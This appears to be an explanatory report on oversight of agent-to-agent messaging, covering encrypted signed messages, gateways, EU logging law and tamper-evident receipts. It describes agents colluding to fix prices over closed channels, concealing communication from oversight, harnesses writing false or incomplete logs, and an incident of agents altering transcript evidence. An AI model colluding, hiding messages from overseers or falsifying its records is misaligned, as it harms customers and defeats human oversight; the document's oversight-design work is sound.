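Delegation makes this harder. If B asks a caterer's agent to supply lunch for the meeting, the caterer's server creates another task with a different ID, and A's operator may see only B's summary of it. Ghumare reports that developers complain about this, because one request can pass through several agents and tools with separate logs. He recommends recording task and conversation IDs from the start. The hotel can use those IDs to connect its own records, but the company still depends on the hotel and the caterer to share theirs.

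People can also intervene while a task is running. If B needs approval for a non-refundable deposit, it can pause the task and explain what it needs, and A can then ask an employee. If the caterer's agent needs approval, B can pass the request back to A, so it may go through two agents before a person reads it. How well informed the employee's decision is depends on the explanation they receive. Ghumare notes that pausing a task does not by itself grant permission, and that B must not assume that approval for one step covers later ones.

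### Gateways within and between organisations

A company with many agents can route their A2A traffic through a gateway that reads each message before passing it on. The gateway can save a copy where the agents can't alter it, check agent cards against the company's list of trusted signers, and hold a booking over 100 dollars until an employee approves it. Staff can then check one log instead of a separate log for every agent.

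This works well when the company's travel agent is talking to its finance agent, because the company is responsible for both and already has access to their messages. The company still has to decide which employees can read the log, which may contain salaries or medical details. The specification forbids logging credentials or personal data unless this is necessary and the logs are properly protected. The gateway also can't record traffic that takes another route, or an agent's reasoning unless the agent sends it.

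When A contacts the hotel, each company can run a gateway at its own end and record only the messages it sends or receives. If a third party such as a travel platform runs the gateway between them, it can see more, including the prices the hotel offers each customer and which companies are planning meetings. An intruder or a dishonest employee at the platform could see this information too. Credentials in the messages would be especially sensitive, and the specification recommends sending them separately over a secure channel.

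End-to-end encryption would hide the booking from the platform, but it would also prevent the platform from running its checks and keeping readable records. The protocol leaves this choice open, because a gateway that reads every message can still meet A2A's requirement for encrypted connections.

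## A draft standard for signed and encrypted agent messages

When two companies' agents use A2A, neither company gets a signed copy of what the other's agent offered, and any gateway on the route can read the conversation. Chapman's *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (2026) proposes an extension to A2A in which each message would carry its author's signature and only the participating agents could decrypt it. The message would also state what the recipient may use the information for and when it expires. Companies that set such limits today usually write them in a contract, which isn't available to the software handling the data.

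This is an experimental proposal by one author, Chapman. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and no IETF group has adopted it. Version 00 is dated 28 July 2026, and version 03, still the newest in late August, is dated 1 August. The draft expires in February 2027 unless Chapman updates it. Microsoft also sees a need for end-to-end encrypted messages between agents and has a separate specification for them, *AGENTMESH WIRE 1.0*.

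### The Governed Object

Chapman calls his signed envelope a Governed Object. Suppose the hotel's agent B offers the meeting room to the company's agent A for 120 dollars, and the offer is good for ten minutes. The envelope might look like this, with the long values cut short:

```
{
  "version": 1,
  "id": "7f3c...",
  "issuerDid": "did:key:z6Mk...",
  "issuedAt": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z",
  "semantic": {"schema": "urn:example:room-offer"},
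  "payload": {"item": "room", "amountCents": 12000},
  "governance": {"purpose": "coordination:proposal", "ttlSeconds": 600},
  "signatureAlgorithm": "ed25519",
  "signature": "mX9..."
}
```

- **version** is the version of the format, which must be 1.
- **id** is different for every object that B signs. Recipients use it to detect replays.
- **issuerDid** identifies the signer. A DID, or decentralised identifier, is a name that its holder can create without a registry. The type used here, did:key, is simply the agent's Ed25519 public key written as text, so anyone who has the name also has the key.
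- **issuedAt** is the time at which B issued the offer, as B reports it.
- **semantic** identifies the kind of content, so that A's software knows which fields to expect in the payload.
- **payload** is the content itself. Chapman advises against decimal fractions, which different programming languages write differently, so the price is in cents.
- **governance** contains the limits on use. A purpose is mandatory. The sender can set the expiry as a number of seconds, as a fixed time, as both, or not at all. If there is no expiry, Chapman advises recipients to apply a maximum lifetime of their own.
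- **signatureAlgorithm** must be "ed25519".
- **signature** covers the other fields, except signatureAlgorithm, in canonical form.

If the hotel later charged 1,200 dollars, A's company could show a court an offer of 120 dollars signed with B's key. The court could check the signature without contacting the hotel or the gateway. It would still need evidence that the key belonged to the hotel, which Chapman leaves to other systems. He recommends that an agent sign its agent card with the same key, which would at least connect the key to the domain where the hotel publishes its card.

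### The encrypted session

For encryption, Chapman uses Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a protocol the IETF published in 2023. MLS gives a group of two or more members shared keys and changes those keys when a member joins or leaves. It provides forward secrecy, so stealing today's encryption keys doesn't reveal messages encrypted with earlier keys. It can also restore secrecy after a theft, once members have replaced their keys.

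A and B would set up a session as follows:

1. B publishes several key packages. Each contains public keys for starting one session, along with B's identifier.
2. A's software fetches one and checks that the identifier and the signing key in it match. If A received an invitation naming a particular identifier, the software also checks that the package has the same one.
3. A's software creates a group containing only A, then adds B. It sends B a welcome message and a ratchet tree, which is a data structure holding the members' public keys.
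4. Both agents derive the same secret keys and start exchanging encrypted Governed Objects. A2A carries the encrypted data inside ordinary message parts.

The gateway now sees only metadata, and can't read "120 dollars" or change it without detection.

Each member of an MLS group has a signing key, which the others use to check who sent a message. Chapman requires this key to be the same Ed25519 key that signs the agent's Governed Objects. Without this rule, an impostor could publish a key package with B's identifier and the impostor's own signing key. A would then start a session with the impostor and treat it as a private session with the hotel. Under Chapman's rule, A's software extracts the public key from B's identifier, finds that it differs from the signing key in the package, and refuses to start the session. The impostor can't fix the mismatch without B's private key.

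For larger groups, Chapman describes an arrangement in which only one member, such as the host of a chat room, may add or remove others. That member must tell all the existing members about each change. If the update reaches only some of them, the rest can't decrypt later messages. The current version has no way to repair such a split, so the agents have to drop the session and start again.

### Six checks before acting

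A recipient must complete six checks, in this order, before it acts on a Governed Object:

1. **Structure.** The required fields are present and have the right types.
2. **Signature.** The signature matches the content and the key in the issuer's identifier.
3. **Sender.** If the object arrived in an MLS session, the member that sent it is also the issuer named in it.
4. **Expiry.** The object has not expired.
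5. **Replay.** The recipient has not already accepted an object with the same issuer and id.
6. **Purpose.** The purpose is on a list that the recipient's own operator set for this kind of work.

Check 3 is easy to leave out because a valid signature seems to show who sent the message. Suppose A's company is holding an event at two hotels, and the hotels' agents, B and C, share a group session with A. In a separate session with C, A signs a request to "reserve the room for 120 dollars". C's hotel turns out to be full, so C sends A's signed request to B in the group session. The request has the right structure and A's signature, it hasn't expired, B has never seen its id, and its purpose is on B's list. If B skipped check 3, it would reserve a room that A never requested from it. The check makes B's software reject the request because A issued it but C sent it.

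This misuse is possible because a Governed Object has no field for the intended recipient. A's software could put the hotel's name in the payload, but Chapman doesn't require it. He also allows agents to send Governed Objects without MLS if the content isn't personal or confidential, and check 3 doesn't apply to those. A signed request sent without MLS could therefore be valid for a hotel that A never meant to contact. Adding a mandatory recipient field would be a simple improvement to the draft.

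The purpose check limits what reaches a particular part of the recipient's software. The hotel might let its booking system accept proposals but not payment instructions. The hotel must choose the permitted purposes itself, since an attacker could otherwise send an object that declared its own purpose acceptable. Chapman also advises recipients not to tell senders exactly why they rejected an object, because an attacker could use the answers to work out which purposes are permitted.

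Passing all six checks doesn't mean A had permission to book. Chapman proposes a public registry of purposes, starting with five for payments, including one for placing a hold on a customer's money and one for taking the money. Software must not place a hold just because a message has that purpose. The software needs a separate confirmation and its own policy, and a company could require an employee's approval at this step.

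*Offline Delivery and Reachability for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) covers agents that are switched off when a message arrives. If B's ten-minute offer waits in a queue overnight, it is valid when it enters the queue but has expired by the time A reads it. A's software therefore has to run the checks when it takes the message out of the queue.

### The expiry error

Chapman also maintains the reference implementation, an open-source program that shows how the draft is meant to work. To test it, he wrote test vectors, which are example messages with the correct result for each. A program that follows the draft should reject the messages that contain altered payloads, expired offers or repeated ids.

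The first run exposed an error in Chapman's program. A sender can give an expiry both as a number of seconds and as a fixed time. Suppose B issued an offer at 10:00 with a lifetime of 600 seconds and a fixed expiry of 31 December 2030. The program used only the fixed time, so it would have treated a ten-minute offer as open for more than four years. Checking the signature would not have revealed the problem, because the signature covered both values and was valid. An employee who read "600 seconds" in the log would have wrongly believed that the software would stop accepting the offer after ten minutes. Chapman changed the draft so that the earlier time always applies, which in this example is 10:10.

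The test worked because he wrote the vectors from the text of the draft. If he had generated them by running the program, they would have recorded the program's mistake as the correct answer.

Chapman had also put off several protections in the program, including the key comparison, replay rejection and check 3, and he says that writing the specification brought several of these gaps to his attention. He has since added all three. Writing the draft also revealed that the program's documentation described one part of a message differently from how the program sent it. Copies of the program could still exchange messages with each other, so only somebody writing a second program from the documentation would have discovered the problem.

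Chapman tested the signing and encryption rules between two processes running his own software, and tested group sessions with three agents. His program also runs on a small public network. The draft describes no independent implementation of the rules. The tests and the network show that the design can work, but not that programs by different developers would agree on what to accept.

### What the draft does not protect

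A recipient that has decrypted a message can ignore its purpose and expiry. If A sends B a list of attendees so that the hotel can print name badges, the hotel can still use the list for advertising. Chapman acknowledges this, but argues that the signed limits make an otherwise undetectable breach traceable to somebody. This seems too optimistic, because A's company might never find out about the advertising, and A's signature proves only what A wrote. To prove that the hotel received the list under those limits, A's company would need something signed by the hotel, such as a reply that quotes the id of A's message.

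Metadata remains visible too. If A exchanges dozens of messages with a law firm and a rival company in one night, whoever runs the gateway could guess that the companies are discussing a merger. MLS doesn't hide such patterns, and Chapman doesn't add anything that would.

Because the key is shared, a thief who obtained A's private key could both join new sessions as A and sign bookings in A's name, and the key comparison and check 3 would both pass. Chapman accepts this risk to prevent the impersonation described earlier, and recommends storing the key in hardware that won't export it. MLS uses different keys for encryption, so the thief couldn't decrypt previously recorded messages with the stolen signing key alone.

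Recovering from a key theft would be awkward. A did:key identifier is the public key in another form, so A can't replace its key without also changing its name. Chapman provides no revocation list, so A's company would have to warn every hotel it deals with, and each hotel would need its own list of keys to reject.

### Three ways for a person to read the messages

People who can no longer rely on a gateway's logs need another way to read the messages. The "governance" in the draft's title refers to limits on how recipients use data, and Chapman sets no rules for human observers. At least three methods could give a person access without giving the gateway access. The comparison below is inferred from the draft's rules, except for the last row.

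| | Readable logs at each endpoint | An auditor in the group | Copies encrypted to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read | Each company, for its own agent | The auditor, for all members | The owner of the agent |
| Can the other company tell? | Not from the protocol | Yes, from the membership list | Not from the protocol |
| What may be missing | Anything the local software doesn't save | Messages before the auditor joined, and other sessions | Anything the agent's software doesn't copy |
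| What the draft provides | A limit on how long recipients keep data | Group sessions, but no auditor's role | Nothing |

Endpoint logs are the easiest to add. A's software has to decrypt B's offer anyway, and can save a copy where A's company can read it. The signature stays attached, so the log contains evidence that outsiders can check. But MLS encryption no longer protects this copy, so anyone who breaks into the log can read every message in it, including ones whose keys the agents have deleted.

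The draft's retention rule is a bigger obstacle. A recipient must not keep a payload after it expires unless a separate legal duty requires it. B's offer expires after ten minutes, so A's company would normally have to delete it at 10:10 and would lose its evidence that the price was 120 dollars. Keeping only the signature wouldn't help, because nobody can check it without the payload. B could set a longer expiry, but then its offer would stay open longer too. The draft uses one expiry date to limit both how long a recipient may act on a message and how long it may keep the content. These limits should be separate fields, because a company may need proof of an offer long after it closes.

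The rule applies only to recipients, so the hotel can keep its own copy of the offer indefinitely. In a dispute, the hotel might have the only remaining record of what it promised.

An auditor in the group would see both companies' messages as they were sent. Both companies would know the auditor was there, because MLS gives every member the list of members. The auditor could notice, before anyone paid, that B's offer of 120 dollars had become a charge of 1,200. But MLS has no read-only members, so the auditor could also send messages, although check 3 would stop it from passing off another agent's signed object as its own message. The member that controls the group could remove the auditor, and A and B could open another session without one. Even within the group, an agent might fail to deliver a message to the auditor, since the draft's delivery rules cover only changes in membership.

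Both companies would have to trust the auditor with their prices, plans and customer data. An auditor that served hundreds of companies would have as much access as the platforms that end-to-end encryption is meant to keep out. This option makes most sense for a few high-value transactions in which both sides already accept the same outside auditor.

With the third option, A's software encrypts a copy of every message with the public key of A's owner and stores it. The company that hosts the agent or its storage can't read those copies, which matters most to people who rent a personal agent from a provider. The copies keep the original signatures, so A couldn't invent an offer from B, but it could leave one out without the owner knowing. Receipts stored outside the agent's control are meant to address the separate problem of keeping records that an agent can't omit or alter. The draft's retention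 limit still applies to the encrypted copies because the owner can decrypt them.

For most dealings between two companies, endpoint logs look like the best starting point. Each company already has a right to see what its own agent sends and receives, and neither has to show its records to a third party unless there is a dispute. But the logs depend on at least one of the companies wanting an honest record.

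### The case for private channels

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, wants agents to make agreements directly, without a platform in the middle. Its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2025), warns that if everyone's agents go through shared platforms, those platforms will control identities, rules and fees, and be able to see everything. The alternative is for each agent to hold its own user's private information and reveal only what a transaction requires.

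The thesis, which ARIA revised in February 2026, gives examples of agreements that people avoid today because they would have to reveal too much. A patient might let a researcher verify one fact from a health record without handing over the record. Companies discussing a merger might exchange sensitive figures and then get proof that the other side had deleted them. A borrower might get the same proof from a lender. With a purpose field of the kind Chapman proposes, the borrower could only ask the lender to delete the data, whereas ARIA wants to use cryptography or secure hardware to prove the deletion. ARIA acknowledges that the cryptography is not yet practical for many uses and that secure hardware is practical but offers weaker guarantees.

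ARIA has backed the programme with nearly £50 million. It plans to open a physical test site in early 2027, where agents will run small businesses and other teams will earn rewards for exposing their weaknesses. Work has already begun on agreements between agents that don't trust each other. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an early project on whether agents can design, negotiate and follow rules for dealing with one another.

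In its thesis, ARIA says an agent should report what it did in a form its user can inspect and verify. But it treats this as an open research question and expects most of the work on components to go into negotiation and security reasoning. Its proposed scoring rewards agents for completing tasks and obeying security policies, such as not leaking data, so an agent could score well and still give its owner a poor account of what it agreed to. If the programme succeeds at private negotiation first, owners may have to wait for reports they can trust.

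Private channels also don't stop an agent from telling the other side too much. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, describes people whose personal agents already message one another. One person had his agent ask his sister's agent for her Netflix code. Hylak would let a roommate's agent ask whether he had recently bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was. Both answers come from the same order history, so permission to use that history can't allow one and block the other. He expects constant permission requests to lead people to switch the controls off. End-to-end encryption would keep outsiders from reading the embarrassing answer, but the roommate would still receive it. The owner needs to see or control what the agent says, and a readable record at the owner's end matters more for that than who carries the message.

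### The case against closed channels

The draft assumes that A and B want protection from outsiders and perhaps from each other. Sometimes the people who need protection are outside the conversation. Suppose the agents of two rival hotels agree never to offer a meeting room for less than 200 dollars. The agreement is signed, encrypted and has a permitted purpose, so all six checks pass. The customers who pay the higher price can't see it, and neither can the platform that carries it. Both hotels have logs, but both profit from keeping the agreement secret.

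ARIA warns in its thesis that teaching agents cryptography may allow misaligned agents or malicious people to collude against humans. It also lists concealing communication from oversight among the things agents can do that people and ordinary software can't. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, cites the thesis as an inspiration for one of its calls for proposals, along with a report in which the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that groups of interacting agents can fail in ways that single agents don't.

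*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) treats interactions between agents as a distinct source of threats, whether the agents communicate directly or through a shared environment. It also examines trade-offs between security and performance in decentralised systems. Checking each agent separately would miss the hotels' agreement if each agent's price seemed reasonable. An observer would need to see both sides of the conversation, or at least compare the prices afterwards.

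People can also fix prices over the phone, and society doesn't respond by recording every call. Investigators can demand documents, employees can report what they know, and suspicious prices can lead to an inquiry. Agents' endpoints can produce exact written records, which makes some of this easier. But two agents may reach an agreement without any employee who could report it. Agents can also negotiate with thousands of counterparties at once, so an occasional inspection covers a smaller share of what they do.

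It therefore matters whether each agent's owner can read a channel that is closed to the carrier, because otherwise nobody can answer an investigator's questions. Neither Chapman's concerns about confidentiality nor ARIA's examples require shutting out the owners. If owners collude with each other, the remaining protection is a duty to keep records and produce them on request.

### Logging and data protection in the EU

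*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system operates. High-risk systems include AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment (Annex III), and AI in products that have their own safety laws (Annex I).

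The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires the system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An organisation that uses the system has a similar duty under Article 26. It must also provide competent human oversight and report risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both duties to keep logs cover only those under the organisation's own control. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

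None of the three articles mentions messages between agents. Article 12 gives a minimum list of log contents only for one type of biometric identification system, which includes the time of each use and the people who checked the result. For other systems, it says what the logs should make possible but not what they must contain. A message between agents could still qualify as an event worth recording. Suppose an employer's recruitment agent rejects an applicant after the applicant's own agent writes that she can't work weekends. Anyone tracing the decision would need to know about that message, which is a good argument that Article 12 covers it. But this is an interpretation, and a provider could argue that recording the decision and the time was enough.

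*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* finds a similar problem in work shared by people and AI. It argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when failures come from unclear roles, delegation or poor oversight. It proposes recording who had authority at each stage, when a person checked the work and who made the final decision. The paper doesn't cover messages between agents, but its reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly when one agent passes a task to another and no person is present to remember it.

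By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts the use and storage of personal data. Chapman cites three of its principles. Organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in incompatible ways, limit it to what they need, and keep it no longer than necessary. The purpose and expiry fields express two of these limits in a form that software can act on. Chapman adds that using the fields doesn't by itself amount to compliance.

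In the recruitment example, the applicant's agent sends the message about weekends with an expiry of one day, so under the draft the employer's agent should delete the content the next day. If the message belongs in the Act's logs, the employer has a legal duty to keep it for six months, and the draft makes an exception for such duties. The GDPR still limits what the employer records and why. A sensible log might contain the sender, the time, the purpose, the stated restriction on weekends and its effect on the decision, but leave out an unrelated medical detail in the same message. Without that detail, nobody could check the original signature from the log. The employer would have to choose between a smaller record and one that an outsider could verify, unless the agents sent the weekend restriction and the medical detail as separately signed objects.

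These rules normally wouldn't cover a hotel booking, because booking a meeting room is not a high-risk use. The AI Act's logging duties wouldn't give A's company a reason to keep B's offer past its expiry, though accounting or tax law might. They also wouldn't require anyone to keep a record of the hotels' agreement to charge at least 200 dollars, though another law might. Even in recruitment, the applicant's personal agent might not be high-risk, and then only the employer would have to keep a record of its side of the conversation.

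## Receipts and logs kept outside the agents' control

A company can log everything its agent sends and receives, but the software that runs the agent usually writes that log. If the software is faulty, or an attacker controls it, the log may be wrong about the messages in dispute. The company has no more reason to trust the hotel's log, since the hotel could edit it before showing it to a court.

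In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness in the harness, the code that carries out a model's tool calls and records what happened. None of the sixteen agent frameworks in the study kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, but the harness itself wrote it, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the remaining framework partial credit.

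A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable, but it doesn't detect records that were false when written. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed verification because nobody had changed them since the harness wrote them.

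Records can also omit events when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, rejected replies were missing for this reason or a similar one, but the records looked complete.

Reading records more carefully helped only a little in detecting alterations, while comparing them with a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues made one careful alteration to each of 115 records. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones, while a panel of people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. The researchers' test environment also kept its own ledger of the traffic between harness and model. On a fresh set of runs, comparing records with this ledger caught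 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The ledger was useful because the harness couldn't write to it, but a company that controlled the harness and the ledger could falsify both records.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Suppose a log of the room booking has four entries:

1. A asks for a room for 120 dollars.
2. B offers one for 120 dollars.
3. A accepts.
4. B confirms the booking.

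To build a hash chain for a log with four entries, the software hashes entry 1, then hashes entry 2 together with that result, and continues until it has a final value that depends on every entry. If somebody changes a figure in entry 2 from 120 to 1,200, every value from there on changes, and an auditor who wrote down the original final value will notice. But whoever keeps the log can recompute the chain after changing an entry, so the chain reveals the change only if somebody else holds the original final value, or if computing it requires a key that the person making the change doesn't have.

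*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests logs whose entries are chained with a secret key. The researchers changed, deleted, reordered or forged entries in ten-entry logs, 500 times in all, and the software detected every attempt. Mathematically, this is the expected result for an attacker without the key, but an operator who held the key could have rewritten the log undetected. Each deletion in the test removed an entry from the middle of the log. Removing the last entry is harder to detect because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

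A Merkle tree arranges the hashes differently. The software hashes each entry separately, giving a, b, c and d, and then combines the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

```
            root = H(m, n)
            /            \
     m = H(a, b)      n = H(c, d)
      /      \         /      \
     a        b       c        d
  entry 1  entry 2  entry 3  entry 4
```

Suppose the company wants to show an auditor that entry 2 is in the log, without revealing the other entries. It hands over entry 2 and the hashes a and n, which together are called an inclusion proof. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get b, combines a and b to get m, and combines m and n to get the root. If the result matches the log's published root, entry 2 is in the log exactly as shown. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, and a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

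A transparency log is a public Merkle tree that only grows. Its operator publishes new roots as entries arrive, and can prove that each new tree contains all the old entries in the same order. A dishonest operator might still show the company one tree and the auditor another. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes the usual defence, in which several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone relies on it, so that everybody sees the same tree.

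No check of the log can reveal an event that nobody entered. If A later cancels and the cancellation never reaches the log, the four entries, the chain and the root are byte for byte the same as for a booking that still stands. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves more generally that, under the proof's assumptions, intact records alone cannot support a claim such as "every action is logged".

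*HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture for investigating failures in groups of agents. Separate recorders number every message on each channel they monitor, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap in the sequence. Messages on a channel without a recorder are never numbered, so their absence from the record leaves no gap.

### One interaction with Sello

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol that keeps the record entirely outside the agent's control. The service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. Figuera compares this to Apple's network for finding lost objects, in which a tag doesn't have to report its own location because passing iPhones report it in a form that only the tag's owner can decrypt.

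Suppose A's company rents A from a provider that runs it on its own servers. The company is the owner, the provider is the operator, and the hotel's agent B is the service. A booking would go as follows:

1. A receives an authorisation token to present to services. The token contains the company's public encryption key and can list the logs to use, and its issuer has signed it.
2. A sends its request to B with the token. B's software checks the issuer's signature and takes the company's key from the token.
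3. B books the room or refuses.
4. B's software writes a receipt containing an identifier for A, the type of action, a hash of A's request, a hash of B's reply, the outcome and the time.
5. It encrypts the receipt with the company's public key, then signs the encrypted receipt with the hotel's private key.
6. It sends the result to a transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.
7. Later, the company hashes its own copy of the token and asks the log for every entry with that hash.
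8. For each entry, the company checks the inclusion proof, looks up the hotel's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt.

The token contains the owner's key so that A can't choose which key B uses. Otherwise, a compromised A could supply an attacker's key, and the company would be unable to read the receipt. Changing the key inside the token breaks the issuer's signature, but the company still has to trust the issuer. If the provider that runs A also issues the tokens, it can insert any key. The company also needs a copy of every token, because it won't search for receipts linked to a token it has never seen.

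The receipt contains hashes of the messages, not their text. If the company kept B's reply offering the room for 120 dollars, it can hash the reply and show that the hotel signed for exactly that text, which A2A alone doesn't let it do. If A deleted the only copy, the receipt shows that A made a booking but not at what price, unless the hotel included the price in an optional field. The hotel signs the encrypted receipt, so in a dispute a court would also need some way to confirm that the receipt decrypts to the text the company presents.

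### What Sello assumes and misses

Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent and the operator's whole infrastructure and can read everything in the log. The attacker doesn't have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key, and at least one service the agent calls is honest. Under these assumptions, the provider can rewrite any of A's local logs but can't forge or alter a receipt from the hotel.

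Sello also deals with part of the stolen-key problem. A thief who has the hotel's key can write any date on a receipt, but can't choose when the log adds it. The company therefore rejects any receipt that, by the log's own time, was added after the hotel revoked the key. Forged receipts that entered the log between the theft and the revocation still pass.

The most serious limit of receipts is that an agent can act without producing any. It might do something that involves no outside service, or use only services that don't issue receipts, and in either case the owner would see an empty log. Figuera sketches a remedy in which chosen services send regular signals, so that a missing signal would be suspicious, but he hasn't built it, and the operator might be able to block the signals.

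A service can also lie. If the hotel and the provider collude, the hotel can sign a receipt for a booking that A never requested. Receipts from other services may expose the lie. For example, if a real booking would also have involved a payment company, the lack of a payment receipt is a reason for suspicion, though not proof. A service that signs the same event twice can also mislead an honest owner, so Figuera has owners treat receipts that match in their details and to the second as one event.

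Even when the receipts exist, the owner may not get them all. If the log holds twenty receipts for A's token and its operator returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. A search can also miss receipts by accident. Sello's reference log is Rekor, a public transparency log for software, whose search index may not cover the field that contains the token's hash. Figuera names three ways to obtain a complete set. The log could sign a statement that its answer is exhaustive, the owner could download the entire log and search it, or services could send receipts to several independent logs. The current version of Sello requires none of these.

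Sello exposes more metadata than Chapman's encrypted messages, where the gateway could see which agents were talking. Anyone can read Sello's log, and each entry shows which service signed it and a hash of the token. An outsider can't turn the hash into a company's name, but can see that one token produced receipts from a hotel, a law firm and a merger adviser in the same week. The hotel received the token, so it knows whose agent presented it and can search the log for that agent's dealings with everyone else. Giving A a separate token for each service would prevent this, but the company would have more tokens to keep.

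### Measured costs

Figuera timed the cryptography on an Apple M2 laptop. Over ten runs of 1,000 receipts, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. The slowest 1% took more than about 1.5 milliseconds to create. These delays are negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to answer. A signed receipt is 467 bytes regardless of message length, so 100,000 of them need about 47 megabytes, and an owner could check that many in roughly 32 seconds of computing time.

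The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they don't include the time it takes to send a receipt to a real log. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. This keeps bookings fast, but A receives its confirmation before anyone knows whether the receipt will reach the log. A company that wanted certainty would have to withhold payment until the receipt arrived there.

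### Who signs, and what they record

Chapman's Governed Objects carry the sender's signature, while Sello's receipts carry the recipient's. If the recipient denies receiving a request, its signed receipt can show that it did, which the sender's signature can't. But the recipient can decline to issue a receipt, whereas a signed request exists as soon as the sender sends it.

Three other designs differ in who keeps the record. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), a signing service on the agent's own side produces receipts, which monitoring programs read as the agent works. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes that organisations hash their agents' most important messages and actions and publish the hashes on a blockchain. In *VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026), every message between the agents of a financial research system goes into a structured envelope.

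| Design | Who signs | What the record contains | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sello | The service that the agent called | Hashes of the request and reply, the outcome and the time | Working code, timed on one laptop |
| Verifiability-First | A service on the agent's side | Hashes of tool inputs and results, and the time | Prototype, 150 test episodes |
| Black Box | The organisation's own agents and recorders, as a recommended extra | Hashes of selected messages, approvals and actions | Proposal without an evaluation |
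| VST | Nobody | Full messages, with their route and status | Working system, one main run |

Other projects use different signers. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, describes a receipt that records whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool. In the reference program, a relay between the agent and the tool signs the receipt, so whoever runs the relay controls the signature, as Figuera points out. Figuera scored Sello against seven such projects and found that only Sello had all four properties he looked for. He chose the properties himself, and at least one score looks doubtful. In his table, he marks a project called Signet as lacking recipient-side signing, although his text describes Signet's tool servers signing responses with their own keys.

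### Receipts for audit agents

In Gupta's design, the company first writes a specification of what A may do, such as "book meeting rooms for up to 100 dollars". Every tool call passes through a wrapper, which hashes the inputs and the result. A local service signs these hashes and adds them to a log. Audit agents, which are simpler programs or small language models, compare the log and A's outputs with the specification. If A tried to book a room for 120 dollars, the audit agents could require A to explain itself, and the system could pause A or block its tools.

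Sello has no such step. Its receipts help an owner reconstruct what happened, while Gupta's are meant to stop an agent partway through. But the agent's operator holds the signing key, so a dishonest one could sign anything. Gupta argues that an agent can't act undetected because every valid tool call goes through the wrapper. This is true only for tools the agent can't reach another way.

Gupta tested the design in 150 episodes with fairly small language models (7 to 13 billion parameters). According to his results table, the system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for simpler log monitoring and 35.4 seconds without a verifier. The receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction in 85% of episodes, compared with 73% for log monitoring.

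The paper's text and table give different figures for several results. The text reports a 12.4% improvement in detection time, but the table's figures imply 45%. The text puts false alarms below 7% and the time to stop a violation at about six seconds, while the table lists 9% and 9.2 seconds. Both sets of figures favour the new design, but the size of the benefit is uncertain until somebody repeats the test.

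### Hashes on a blockchain

Brömme's proposal responds to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and some tried to alter the evidence in their transcripts. An organisation would record an important event in canonical form, hash the record and place the hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The full record would stay in the organisation's own storage. If anyone edited it later, its hash would no longer match the one on the blockchain.

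Suppose an employee approves a non-refundable deposit for the meeting room. The company would publish a hash of the approval and another of the payment instruction that A then sent. An auditor could check that both records are unchanged and that each existed by a certain time. The order of the hashes on the blockchain doesn't prove that the approval came first, because the network may not process them in the order they were submitted. Brömme would therefore have a separate controller number and link the events before publishing anything.

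The hash doesn't guarantee that the record is genuine, because a compromised recorder can discard the real message and publish a valid hash of a harmless substitute. Brömme recommends signed events, keys in secure hardware and a separation of duties to make this harder. The paper contains no performance or security tests, and its main example, a team of agents fixing a cloud setting, is hypothetical.

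In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a prototype that records each action, including any human approval and the agent that requested it, in a hash chain. It groups the entries into Merkle trees and publishes one 32-byte value per group on a blockchain. Recording added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Based on 100 transactions on a test network, publishing the values for 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost an estimated 2.30 dollars.

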